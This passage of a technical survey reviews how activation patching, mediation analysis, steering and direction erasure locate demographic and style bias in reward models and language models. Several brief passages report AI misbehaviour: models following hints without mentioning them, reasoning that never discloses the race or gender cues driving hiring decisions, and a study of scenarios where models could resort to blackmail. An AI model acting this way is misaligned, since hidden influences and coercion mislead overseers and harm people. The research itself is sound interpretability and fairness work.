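The results also depend on the comparison text. In the name task, some heads detect that a name has appeared twice. They show up clearly when the comparison sentence has no repeated name. When the comparison sentence only swaps the two names, both sentences contain a repetition, and none of the four heads in one group of these heads ranks among the top 26.

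The same problem would affect a reward model test that compares "I am a woman." with "I am a man." An activation that responds to any mention of gender would take the same value in both texts, so its measured effect would be zero. Kumar and colleagues found that adding either prefix changed the scores, so such an activation might affect them. Finding it would require comparing against a text with no prefix or a neutral prefix.

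### Holding style neurons fixed in a reward model

Shinoda and colleagues applied the controlled direct effect to actual reward models. They treated the ordinary score difference between two responses, x₁ and x₂, as a total effect, and replaced it with

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*),

where m* is the set of median values at which they froze their style neurons.

The researchers ranked neurons by the correlation between their last-token activations and each style feature, measured on 500 benchmark items. They then took equal numbers of neurons from the top and bottom of each ranking. An automated search over 100 settings chose how many neurons to freeze for each feature. It selected 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and 0.085% in a larger one called FsfairX.

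The changes were modest and uneven:

| Measure | GRM before | GRM after | FsfairX before | FsfairX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all RewardBench test pairs | 88.96% | 89.13% | 86.68% | 86.80% |
| Accuracy where the better response has fewer paragraphs | 90.68% | 89.61% | 75.63% | 74.91% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has more elaborate formatting | 45.68% | 47.59% | 49.82% | 49.04% |
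| Share of training pairs in which the model preferred the longer response | 54.85% | 51.71% | 63.19% | 63.35% |

GRM relied less on length after the edit, while FsfairX hardly changed. Shinoda and colleagues suggest this is because the search froze far fewer neurons in FsfairX. Training language models with scores from the edited reward models also had mixed results. With GRM's scores, a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, while a Gemma model's fell from 57.2% to 56.6%.

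All five features concern style, so the experiment provides no evidence about protected attributes. It does show that researchers can freeze a small set of neurons in a reward model without damaging its accuracy. This method would be useful in a demographic test, but it would need two changes.

The results depend on which neurons are chosen. A neuron can correlate with length without affecting the score, and a neuron that affects the score may respond both to length and to something legitimate, such as how thorough an answer is. For demographics, the neurons that correlate most with the word "woman" in ordinary text might respond to topics that appear more often alongside it. Shinoda and colleagues used benchmark performance to choose how many neurons to freeze and to settle on the median as the value to freeze them at. Choosing neurons to improve accuracy won't necessarily find the ones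 that carry the most bias.

The two responses in a benchmark pair differ in content as well as style, so the formula gives the direct effect of exchanging one whole response for another. Measuring the direct effect of a gender cue would require x₁ and x₂ to be a counterfactual pair. The experimenter should also hold the neurons at several values of m*, because the size of the remaining gap can depend on the value chosen.

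### Reasoning text as a mediator

Some AI judges write out their reasoning before they give a score or verdict. This text can be a mediator, because a name in the prompt can change what the judge writes, which can change the score or verdict. Researchers can read the text directly, unlike an activation.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in hiring decisions. They asked Qwen3-8B, a language model that reasons in text before answering, whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. This task resembles a judge's, though Qwen3-8B is not a reward model. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a Black or White woman or man. For each résumé and type of name, they generated 500 answers with reasoning, then clustered the sentences by meaning. One common reason for rejection was that the candidate seemed overqualified.

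They then fitted a regression for each of eight résumés, comparing names typical of Black women with names typical of White men. Each regression predicted the decision from the type of name and 16 yes/no variables, each recording whether a sentence from one cluster appeared. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

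This is weaker evidence than an intervention because the regression relies only on observations of which sentences appear. Suppose the name shifts the model towards rejection before it writes anything, and this shift produces both the remark about being overqualified and the final "no". The regression would attribute the effect to the remark, even if deleting it would leave the decision unchanged. This is ordinary confounding, which can remain even if the cross-world problem is gone. *MediPFN* (2026) points out that an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome can bias the indirect effect even when researchers assign the treatment independently.

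Macar and colleagues give an example of the difference between prediction and causation. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, because the earlier reasoning has already settled the answer.

The 77.5% can't be attributed to race or gender alone, because the names differ in both. The result also may not apply to candidates whom the model almost always accepts or rejects, because Macar and colleagues chose the eight résumés for the variation in the model's answers, which averaged 46% "yes".

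They had stronger evidence that the sentences matter. They restarted the model just before and just after each sentence and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed. Sentences that raised this chance tended to appear more often for the group the model favoured, although the correlation was only 0.25. These restarts estimate the effect of each type of sentence, but not the share of the name's effect that passes through the reasoning as a whole.

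An experimenter could measure that share by taking the reasoning that the model wrote for one name, placing it after the prompt with the other name, and letting the model finish. Averaging over many samples gives the mixed case r(0, g(1)), where g is the reasoning. The experimenter would first need to replace names and pronouns in the reasoning with neutral words, or it would still contain the cue.

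Macar and colleagues did this kind of transplant with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and selected 40 cases where it chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first part of its reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint's influence did not come through any single sentence, so an auditor who searches a judge's reasoning for one biased remark could miss a similar effect from a name.

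Editing the reasoning by hand is less reliable. In a separate experiment on scenarios where models could resort to blackmail, sentences the researchers wrote and inserted barely changed the outcome, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated in context changed it much more. A test that replaces a judge's reasoning with an artificial neutral passage could therefore understate the reasoning's importance.

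## Activation patching in a reward model

Activation patching is the standard way to replace an activation with its value from another text. The experimenter records the activation in part of a network on one text, copies it into a run on a second text, and measures how much the output changes. A reward model outputs a score, so the change is measured in reward points.

### One demographic pair, step by step

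Two short stories, A and B, are identical except that the engineer is "he" in A and "she" in B.

1. Check that both texts have the same number of tokens, with the cue at the same positions. If the tokenizer splits one first name into four pieces and keeps the other whole, every later word shifts by three places, and copying position 20 onto position 20 transfers the activation of a different word.
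2. Run the reward model on both texts, store the activations, and record the scores r_A and r_B. The total gap is r_A − r_B.
3. Run the model on B again. When it reaches the chosen component, replace that component's output with the stored output from A, and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Record the patched score, r_patched, and calculate

share = (r_patched − r_B) / (r_A − r_B).

If A scores 2.0, B scores 1.4 and the patched run scores 1.7, the component accounts for 50% of the gap in this direction.

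Researchers usually start with a clean text, on which the model shows the behaviour they want to explain, and a corrupted text, on which it doesn't. They can then patch in either direction. Denoising copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, to test whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies the activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, to test whether the behaviour depends on the component. In the reward-lens software, Nadaf treats the preferred response as clean and the rejected one as corrupted.

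Neither side of a demographic pair, such as "he" and "she", is a clean original that the other corrupts, so the experimenter should patch in both directions and report both results. These results are the indirect effects from the two starting points, and they can differ a lot. In the short-story example, they were 22% and 67% of the same penalty.

### When the total gap is close to zero

A stray shift of 0.03 points adds 5 percentage points to the share when the total gap is 0.6, but 150 when the gap is 0.02. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran into this problem with Mistral-7B, a language model with no reward head. The model predicted how survey respondents would answer opinion questions, given details such as their religion and political party. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions towards the new group's real answers by only 0.0020 on Robbani's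 distance measure. Patching one layer moved them by 0.0034, a share of 170%, but this shift was not statistically significant.

Averaging the shares over many pairs doesn't help if the gaps differ in sign. In the test by Demir and colleagues, a Skywork reward model scored identical responses 0.24 points higher on average under the "white" prompt, but the gap averaged 0.51 points when its sign was ignored. The comparisons favouring the "black" prompt therefore had gaps of about 0.4 points, so they were not just noise around zero. Reporting patching effects in reward points is safer. If a percentage is necessary, the experimenter can divide the average effect by the average gap.

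### Choosing what to copy

The experimenter can copy the whole residual stream at a position, the output of one attention or MLP block, or the output of one attention head. In Mistral-7B, each layer has 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 of the 4,096 numbers that the layer then mixes together. Robbani patched a head by replacing its 128 numbers.

The effect of a patch depends on the token position as well as the layer. Tokens before the cue have identical activations in both runs, so copying them does nothing. Copying at the cue token tests whether later parts of the network still depend on the information there, and copying at the last token tests whether the information has already reached the position that the reward head reads. When Robbani patched one to three heads at the last token, the predictions did not change. Patching all 32 heads of layer 11 at the token that named the identity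 recovered 41% of the full effect for age and party. The two tests differed in both position and number of heads, so comparing them doesn't show which made the difference.

Path patching is even narrower because it copies only what one component passes to another and leaves the rest of the first component's influence unchanged. It could test whether information about "she" reaches the last token through a particular attention head. Nadaf lists path patching at the level of token positions as future work for reward-lens.

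### Large effects that locate nothing

Some patches succeed in every network. If the experimenter copies the residual stream at every position after a given layer, the later layers receive no information from B, so the score must equal r_A. At the start of the network, copying it at the cue token alone is enough, just as replacing every neuron at the profession word reproduced the total effect in GPT-2.

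| Residual stream copied at | Share in the earliest layers | Share in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Every position | 100% | 100% |
| The cue token only | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| The last token only | Near 0% | Near 100% |

These results would be the same for a reward model that penalises women and for one that penalises a rare word. A large effect in the early layers therefore only repeats the input swap. The middle layers are informative because attention moves the information there, so the share of the effect at the cue token falls and the share at later positions rises. The experimenter can then patch individual heads to find out which ones move it.

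Van Koevering and Field reported early-layer effects of this kind in *It's How You Ask* (2026). They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version used phrasing that linguists associate with women, such as hedges, tag questions and "we", and the other was more direct. Language models tended to answer the first version in plainer language, especially for emails and job applications. Asking the model to sign off with a typically male or female name made almost no difference.

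Van Koevering and Field then patched Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which generates text and has no reward head. For 1,034 prompt pairs, they replaced one layer's activations on the women-associated version with those from the direct version. They measured the effect as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The divergence averaged 6.57 at layer 0, stayed between 6.4 and 6.6 through layer 7, and then declined to 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. They conclude that phrasing has its effect through representations in the early layers, which developers could target.

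The patching results don't support that conclusion. Patching an early layer comes closest to swapping the prompt, so the largest effects would appear there no matter where the network processes phrasing. The effect at layer 22 is also only 17% smaller than at layer 0, so it isn't sharply localized. A useful baseline would be the divergence between the two original prompts with no patch. If that is also about 6.5, patching the early layers only reproduces the swap. Van Koevering and Field report neither this baseline nor a control that copies activations from an unrelated request.

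The divergence also measures only how much the output changed, not whether it became more like the answer to the direct prompt. The two versions differ in length and wording, so their positions don't match up, and some of the change may come from mixing unrelated words. Readers also rated the women-associated versions less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33), so part of the effect could be a response to awkward prompts.

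### Patching two actual reward models

Nadaf patched activations in two models with reward heads, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. ArmoRM is similar in size, but it scores 19 qualities and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt.

The analysis starts from the split of the score into one contribution per component. This split needs a qualification. Before the reward head reads h, a final normalization divides it by its overall size, s. If a component added the vector c to h, its contribution is

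w · c / s,

once w includes the normalization's fixed weights. With s held at its value in that run, the contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the score. Changing one component also changes s, however, and with it every other contribution. For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions as w, so its contributions describe an average of the qualities and not the score that the model actually gives.

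Nadaf calculated contributions for about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses per model. The largest contributions came from late in the network. In each category of pairs, the last MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. In Skywork, the score difference typically reached half its final value only after 90% of the layers.

Nadaf then took one pair from each of three categories, patched each of the 64 attention and MLP parts in turn, and compared the parts' ranking by contribution with their ranking by patching effect. The comparison used rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

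| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A component's contribution did not predict its patching effect in either model. On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs in Skywork made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points). The first two MLPs had the largest patching effects (30.31 and 11.53 points), followed by the first attention part (6.09 points). Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that parallel routes make up for a missing late MLP but nothing can make up for a missing early one.

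The experiment used only three pairs per model, and the two responses in each pair differ in content, wording and length. An effect of 30.31 points is hard to interpret as a share of the gap between helpful and less helpful responses, because that gap averaged 6.4. The patched run probably combined the words of one response with first-layer output computed from the words of another, so it did not resemble a normal run on either response.

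The last MLP's near-zero patching effect probably comes from how reward-lens handles responses of different lengths. The tool copies activations position by position until the shorter text ends. If the source text is shorter, the last token of the other text keeps its own activation, which is the one the reward head uses. Redundancy can't explain the result, because only the final normalization follows the last MLP and no later layer can compensate for the patch. If the MLP's contributions to the two responses differ by several points, copying one over the other at the last token should change the score by a similar amount.

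The general warning still holds, because only patching measures what later layers do with a component's output. A gender variable in layer 10 could contribute almost nothing directly and still determine the whole gap. But the figures −0.256 and −0.027 should not be applied to demographic tests, because pairs that differ in one word avoid the length problem and most of the differences in content. The correlation across such pairs could be much higher or lower.

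### Estimating the effects from a gradient

Patching all 64 parts for a single pair took Nadaf about half an hour on one A100 processor. A thousand pairs would take about 500 hours at that speed, and testing individual heads would take far longer.

Attribution patching is a shortcut that the researcher Neel Nanda described in 2023. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the contributions in the previous test. Let δ be the difference between a component's activations on the two texts. A gradient, ∇r, shows how fast the score changes as each number in the activation changes, and the estimated patching effect is

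∇r · δ.

One backward pass gives the gradient of the score with respect to every component's activation. Multiplying a component's gradient by the change in its activation estimates the effect of patching it. The estimate is exact if the score responds linearly to the activation. Suppose instead that the score contains the term −0.5g², where g is an activation that is 0 on one text and 1 on the other. Raising g from 0 to 1 changes the score by −0.5, but the slope at g = 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0 and the component looks irrelevant. Lowering g from 1 to 0 changes the score by +0.5, but the slope at g = 1 is −1, so the estimate is +1.0, twice the true effect.

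Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On one GPT-2 task, a head that ranked 7th by its true effect ranked 27th by the estimate.

They split the error into two terms:

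error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H describes how the slope itself changes as the activation changes. Most of that curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Estimates based on the component alone were off by a factor of 2 to 66 and had almost no correlation with the real curvature. This matters for a reward model because a linear reward head doesn't make the earlier layers linear.

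Dividing the size of the first term by the size of the estimate gives a warning score. In tests on the language model Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. Adding the term to the estimate usually reduced the error, from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task. On another task, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the two activations were too far apart for a single correction. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%.

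Most of the errors arose from texts that differed in only one token or name, so closely matching a demographic pair does not prevent them. Zhang and Wang did not test reward models. An experimenter could use gradients to shortlist components, but should patch them before making any claims about bias.

### Backups and counterweights

Patching a route can change little even when that route carries the whole effect of a cue. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, in the task of choosing between two names. Three attention heads normally write the right name, which leads the wrong one by 2.57 points. Switching off all three lowers the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Switching off the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

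Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make any search that tests one component at a time fail. Gong and colleagues prove that an inactive backup and an irrelevant component can give identical measurements as long as the main route works. They therefore switch off the main components first, then measure how much more each remaining component matters. Ranking the heads by this increase separated the eight known backups from the others with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67.

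Comparing the two patching directions can hint at redundancy. In the earlier example of two variables that each trigger the same 0.5-point deduction, copying either one into the unpenalised text produces the whole deduction, but copying either one the opposite way removes none of it. Only copying both together changes the score by 0.5 points in both directions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same pattern for networks with several carriers that are each strong enough alone, where patching one can flip the output but removing one does not.

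Jointly patching a large enough set of components is equivalent to swapping the input, so the aim is to find a small set that closes the gap in both directions. Trying every set is impossible. A practical alternative, suggested by the procedure of Gong and colleagues, is to patch the strongest components, keep that patch in place, and test the rest again.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating components were pushing against the main signal all along, and that the push weakens when the signal does. They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Instead of deleting the main signal, they varied it by a dose λ, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). The contribution E of a later component followed

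E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they worked against the main signal.

A counterweight like this would have a negative share in a demographic test. Say a gender variable lowers the score of a story about a woman by 0.6 points, and a later component reads that variable and adds back 0.2. The total gap is 0.4. Patching the gender variable removes both effects and closes the gap. Patching only the counterweight widens the gap to 0.6, so its share is −50%. An experimenter who ranked components by the size of their effects and ignored the sign could mistake the counterweight for a source of the bias, and removing it would make the model more biased.

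### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to patch demographic pairs in a reward model with a reward head. The closest work on reward models concerns style. Shinoda and colleagues tried a form of patching in which they copied the values of the neurons they had linked to style from one response's run into the other's, but using fixed median values instead did better on benchmarks. They found most of these neurons in the early layers. The neurons correlate with features such as length, so their location doesn't establish that the bias reaches the score from there.

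The closest work on demographics concerns models that generate text. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* copies activations between prompts that differ in one identity word, such as "White" and "Black". *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports a narrower intervention in OLMo-7B-Instruct while it wrote descriptions of patients. The researchers copied a "male" activation into layer 18 at the last token of the disease's name. The patch failed at the activation's natural strength, but it changed the patient's gender in every description once they had at least doubled that strength.

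Demir and colleagues' prompt pairs would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. The reward model they tested is openly available, the scored responses are identical, and the size of the effect is known. The prompts in a pair differ in little more than one word, so their token lengths should usually match.

For each prompt pair, the experimenter would take one response written for each version and calculate D, the difference of differences. They would then copy activations from the first prompt's runs into the second prompt's runs, for both responses, and recalculate D. A complete swap brings D to zero. They would patch the residual stream at the cue token first, layer by layer, then at later positions, and then patch the heads in the layers where the effect moves. Recording the raw gap as well would show whether the components behind the constant shift of 0.24 points also produce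 the bonus for tailored responses, and it is this bonus that affects GRPO.

Several controls, most of them adapted from Robbani, would help with interpretation:

| Control | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|
| Copy a run's own activations into itself | The score changes, so the code has an error |
| Copy the residual stream at every position | The share is not 100%, so the texts or positions don't match |
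| Patch randomly chosen heads | They do as well as the chosen heads, so the location isn't special |
| Copy from another prompt that names the same group | The score changes as much, so the patch carries context and not only the group |
| Copy the right activation with its numbers in random order | The effect is as large, so any disturbance of that size would do |
| Patch pairs that differ in "left-handed" and "right-handed" | The same heads matter, so they may carry any description of a person |

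The donor controls can also help explain a puzzling result. When Robbani patched a single head for race and religion, the predictions moved slightly away from the target group's real answers on average. In all 12 pairs of identities, patching that head gave worse results than patching a random one. Further tests showed that this happened only when the activation came intact from another identity, so the effect was not just damage from a large disturbance.

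The statistics should treat prompt pairs, not responses, as the independent observations. Robbani asked 20 questions for each of 12 pairs. For age and party, treating all 240 results as independent gave a p-value of 0.003. Averaging within pairs first gave 0.019, which did not survive correction for the number of tests. Demir and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so treating each response as independent could easily overstate significance there too. The best of more than a thousand heads will look important by luck alone if it is chosen and measured on the same prompts, so the experimenter should choose components on one half of the prompts and measure their effects on the other, keeping all versions of an original prompt in the same half.

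Even a clean result on race would show only how the words "black" and "white" affect the score inside the model, because every race pair in this dataset uses those words. A first name or a dialect might affect the score through a different route.

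## Steering and erasing a demographic direction

Activation patching copies everything a component computed about a text, so a patch meant to transfer gender may also transfer other information. A narrower intervention changes the activation along a single direction, a vector assumed to represent a concept, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method is to subtract averages. The experimenter runs the model on many texts that signal each group, records the activation h at one layer, and computes

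d = (average h for group 1) − (average h for group 0), u = d / ‖d‖.

The length ‖d‖ is the distance between the two averages, and u is the same arrow shortened to length 1.

The weights v of a probe that predicts the group as σ(v · h + c) can also serve as the direction. This direction can differ from one based on differences between activations, because a classifier gives less weight to entries of h that vary a lot within each group. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried six methods for finding the directions along which irrelevant cues sway AI judges. Three summarised differences between activations and three drew a boundary between groups. Methods of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91, but across the two kinds the similarity was only 0.55 to 0.65, an angle of about 50 to 57 degrees. The gender direction found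 in a model therefore depends on the method used to find it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Its encoder computes feature strengths z = E(h), and its decoder rebuilds h ≈ D(z). Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term keeps most features at zero. Each feature has its own direction, the vector that the decoder adds when the feature is active. The experimenter then looks for features that are more active for one group.

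### Moving and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and erasure removes the part of h that lies along it:

- Steering: h′ = h + αu
- Erasure: h′ = h − (u · h)u
- Affine editing: h′ = h − (u · h − m)u

Suppose u · h averages 6 for texts about women and 4 for texts about men. Steering with α = 2 raises u · h from 4 to 6 for a typical text about a man. Erasure sets u · h to 0 for every text, a value that ordinary texts may never have. Affine editing sets it to a chosen value m, usually the midpoint, 5. With an autoencoder, the experimenter sets the chosen features to zero and decodes the rest.

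Erasure gives a guaranteed result if it happens just before a linear reward head. The average gap between the groups there is w · d, and after erasure it becomes

w · [d − (u · d)u] = w · (d − d) = 0.

Erasing d removes the average gap on the texts used to compute d, whether d represents gender, rare words or clumsy phrasing, so testing the edit requires other texts.

In Demir and colleagues' data, a direction averaged over all the answers would mostly capture the constant shift between prompts. Erasing it could close the raw gap without changing the own-prompt bonus, which is the part that affects GRPO.

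### Four claims about a direction

A report that a model has a "gender direction" could mean any of these:

- Encoding: a probe can read the attribute from the activations.
- Control: moving the activations along the direction changes the output.
- Mediation: when the cue changes in ordinary text, its effect on the output passes through the direction.
- Removal: erasing the direction removes the cue's effect.

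A reward model can encode a protected attribute along a direction that has no effect on the score. Steering along a direction can change the score even if the attribute's own effect doesn't pass through that direction, and when the effect does pass through it, erasing the direction may not remove the effect. Three toy reward models prove these points. In each, the cue a is 0 or 1, q is quality, and the network computes g = a along the direction.

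| Model | Score | Gap in ordinary text | What an experimenter would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | q | 0 | A probe reads g perfectly, but moving g changes nothing |
| Threshold | q − 2·max(0, g − 5) | 0 | Raising g to 8 lowers the score by 6, but the cue never takes g above 1 |
| Backup | q − 0.5·max(g, k), where k = a | −0.5 | Copying g = 1 into a text with a = 0 produces the whole penalty, but erasing g everywhere leaves the gap at −0.5, because k remains |

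Removal doesn't prove mediation by the attribute either, since the edit before the reward head closes the average gap whatever the direction means.

Knowing that a network encodes a demographic attribute reveals little about how that attribute affects its output. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) ranked neurons in three small language models by how strongly they responded when one demographic word changed, then switched off between 1 and 40 of the top-ranked ones. Stereotyped answers became rarer in some tests and more common in others. The ranking did not account for the sign of each response, so it mixed neurons that made stereotyped answers more likely with neurons that made them less likely.

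### Hiring decisions before and after an edit

Some of the best evidence for removal comes from language models that make decisions, not from reward models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose names suggested different races and genders, using prompts that all warned against discrimination. With simple prompts, four openly available models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a real company's name, location and culture description raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. Across all the models tested, including closed ones such as GPT-4o, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

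Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the influence of demographics. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They then applied affine editing to the four open models. They calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, and held the activations at the midpoint along both directions at every layer and token. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Average acceptance rates in unbiased settings moved by at most 1.8 points, so the gaps did not shrink merely because the models rejected everyone.

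The edit also reduced a gap based on alumni networks. Without names, models favoured candidates in networks at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks contrast their results with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased a race subspace from two smaller models. That edit removed about half of the bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

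This is good evidence for removal in these models and tests, but weaker evidence about mediation, because an edit to every layer and token can't show where the names had their effect.

The models probably still encode race after the edit. Karvonen and Marks divided each entry of d by its standard deviation before computing u, which limited the damage to the Gemma-3 models but means that u generally isn't parallel to d. Suppose d = (1, 1) and the second entry's standard deviation is twice the first's. Then u is proportional to (1, 0.5), and editing along it leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) between the group averages, about a third as long as d. A linear probe could still use that difference to predict race. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts.

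### Equal mortgage decisions and a large push

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model whose decisions showed almost no racial gap to remove. They gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, another language model without a reward head, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with names typical of White people and 27.13% of those with names typical of Black people. The decision differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The model's confidence did not differ significantly either.

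Inside the network, however, the length of the average difference d between the two sets of names grew from near 0 to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as the model amplifying a demographic signal. But d was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the activations as a whole grew about as fast as d between those layers.

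The steering experiment used 32 approved applications with White-associated names. It added αd to their activations, with α between 5 and 40, to push them towards the average for Black-associated names. Between layers 18 and 24, the largest push (α = 40) turned almost all the approvals into denials.

An α of 1 would add the average difference between the two sets of names. At α = 40, the added vector is about 40% as long as the activation itself. The paired applications show that a difference of the natural size has almost no effect. The steering result therefore shows that the direction can control the output, and a network like the Threshold model would give the same result. Alternatively, the effect might be proportional to α, so that a name has a fortieth of the effect of steering at α = 40. That could matter for a borderline applicant, but the comparison of confidence levels showed no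 sign of it.

The reported asymmetry between groups is also hard to interpret. Tripathy and Buckmann reasoned that if the model treated the groups symmetrically, pushing approved Black applicants towards White should cause about as many denials as pushing approved White applicants towards Black. But if adding d makes approval less likely, subtracting d should make it more likely, so approved Black applicants pushed towards White would stay approved. It is better to compare approved White applicants pushed towards Black with denied Black applicants pushed towards White. Few of those denied applicants became approved, so there is some asymmetry. Part of it may come from how far the applicants were from the approval threshold, since the model denied nearly three quarters of applications and some applicants had very low credit scores.

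The pattern did not hold across models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, the two permitted answers together had less than half of the probability, so steering disrupted the model's ability to answer.

For a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann computed d from pairs of names within the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions. This rules out the idea that any two sets of names differ as much as the Black and White sets. It is weaker evidence that the direction of d matters, because α multiplies the length of d, so a shorter vector also changes the activations less. Scaling the placebo vectors to the same length as the original would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.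 The same problem affects a test in which they added layer 46's d at layer 24. This reversed all 32 approvals at α = 10, but layer 46's vector was also much longer than layer 24's.

They also searched for race in sparse autoencoder features at four layers. The features that differed most between the two sets of names had no recognisable connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or a dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small to include one for race. Failing to find a demographic feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the attribute.

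### What post-training changes

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied where in training such effects arise. They asked 29 language models to choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with gender, race and disability stated on each résumé. Some of the models had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. These models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

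They compared ten post-trained models with the versions that existed before post-training. On their log scale, post-training added 396% to the advantage for women, 413% to the advantage for Black candidates and 152% to the penalty for disability. It also made the models respond far more to qualifications, which changes how those percentages look. The table divides each demographic coefficient by the coefficient for one year of education:

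| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for women | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Advantage for Black candidates | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |
| Penalty for disability | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |

By this measure, post-training barely changed the weight of gender and race relative to education, and it reduced the relative weight of disability. But education is the qualification whose influence grew most, and relative to school grades, the advantage for women grew by about 40%. Post-training made demographic labels matter more to the final decision, but much of that came with a general increase in how much the models respond to résumé content.

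For the internal measure, Wang and colleagues changed one label on one candidate and recorded the resulting change in the last token's activation at each layer. They then projected it onto the model's decision axis:

contribution = (h_changed − h_original) · (e₁ − e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the output vectors for choosing candidate 1 and candidate 2. In the last layer of Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted this contribution by +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability.

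Wang and colleagues changed the label themselves, so the label caused the change in activation that this measure captures. But they did not alter any activation to see its effect, so the measure doesn't test mediation or removal. In the last layer, the projection roughly restates the total effect on the choice. In an earlier layer, it leaves out what later layers do with the difference, which is also a weakness of Nadaf's component contributions.

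Wang and colleagues also found less material about disability than about race or gender in the safety portion of Olmo-3's training data. With only three attributes to compare, this explanation for the difference in treatment is plausible but untested.

### Which biases yield to a linear edit in scoring models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) erased directions in five reward models with reward heads, including three from the Skywork family. For each bias they could describe with paired texts, they averaged the last-token activations just before the reward head for each side of the pairs, subtracted one average from the other, and erased the resulting direction.

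| Bias | What happened |
|---|---|
| Length | Differences in accuracy between concise and wordy correct answers shrank |
| Hedged wording, such as "I'm not entirely sure" | The penalty shrank in all five models |
| Position of the answer in a list | Variation between positions shrank significantly in three models |
| Agreeing with the user | The edit could not reduce agreement with wrong users without costs such as less agreement with right ones |
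| Writing style of particular language models | Fein and colleagues judged it too entangled with content for a simple linear edit |

None of these is a demographic bias. Fein and colleagues expect fairness problems to resist a linear edit, but they have not shown this.

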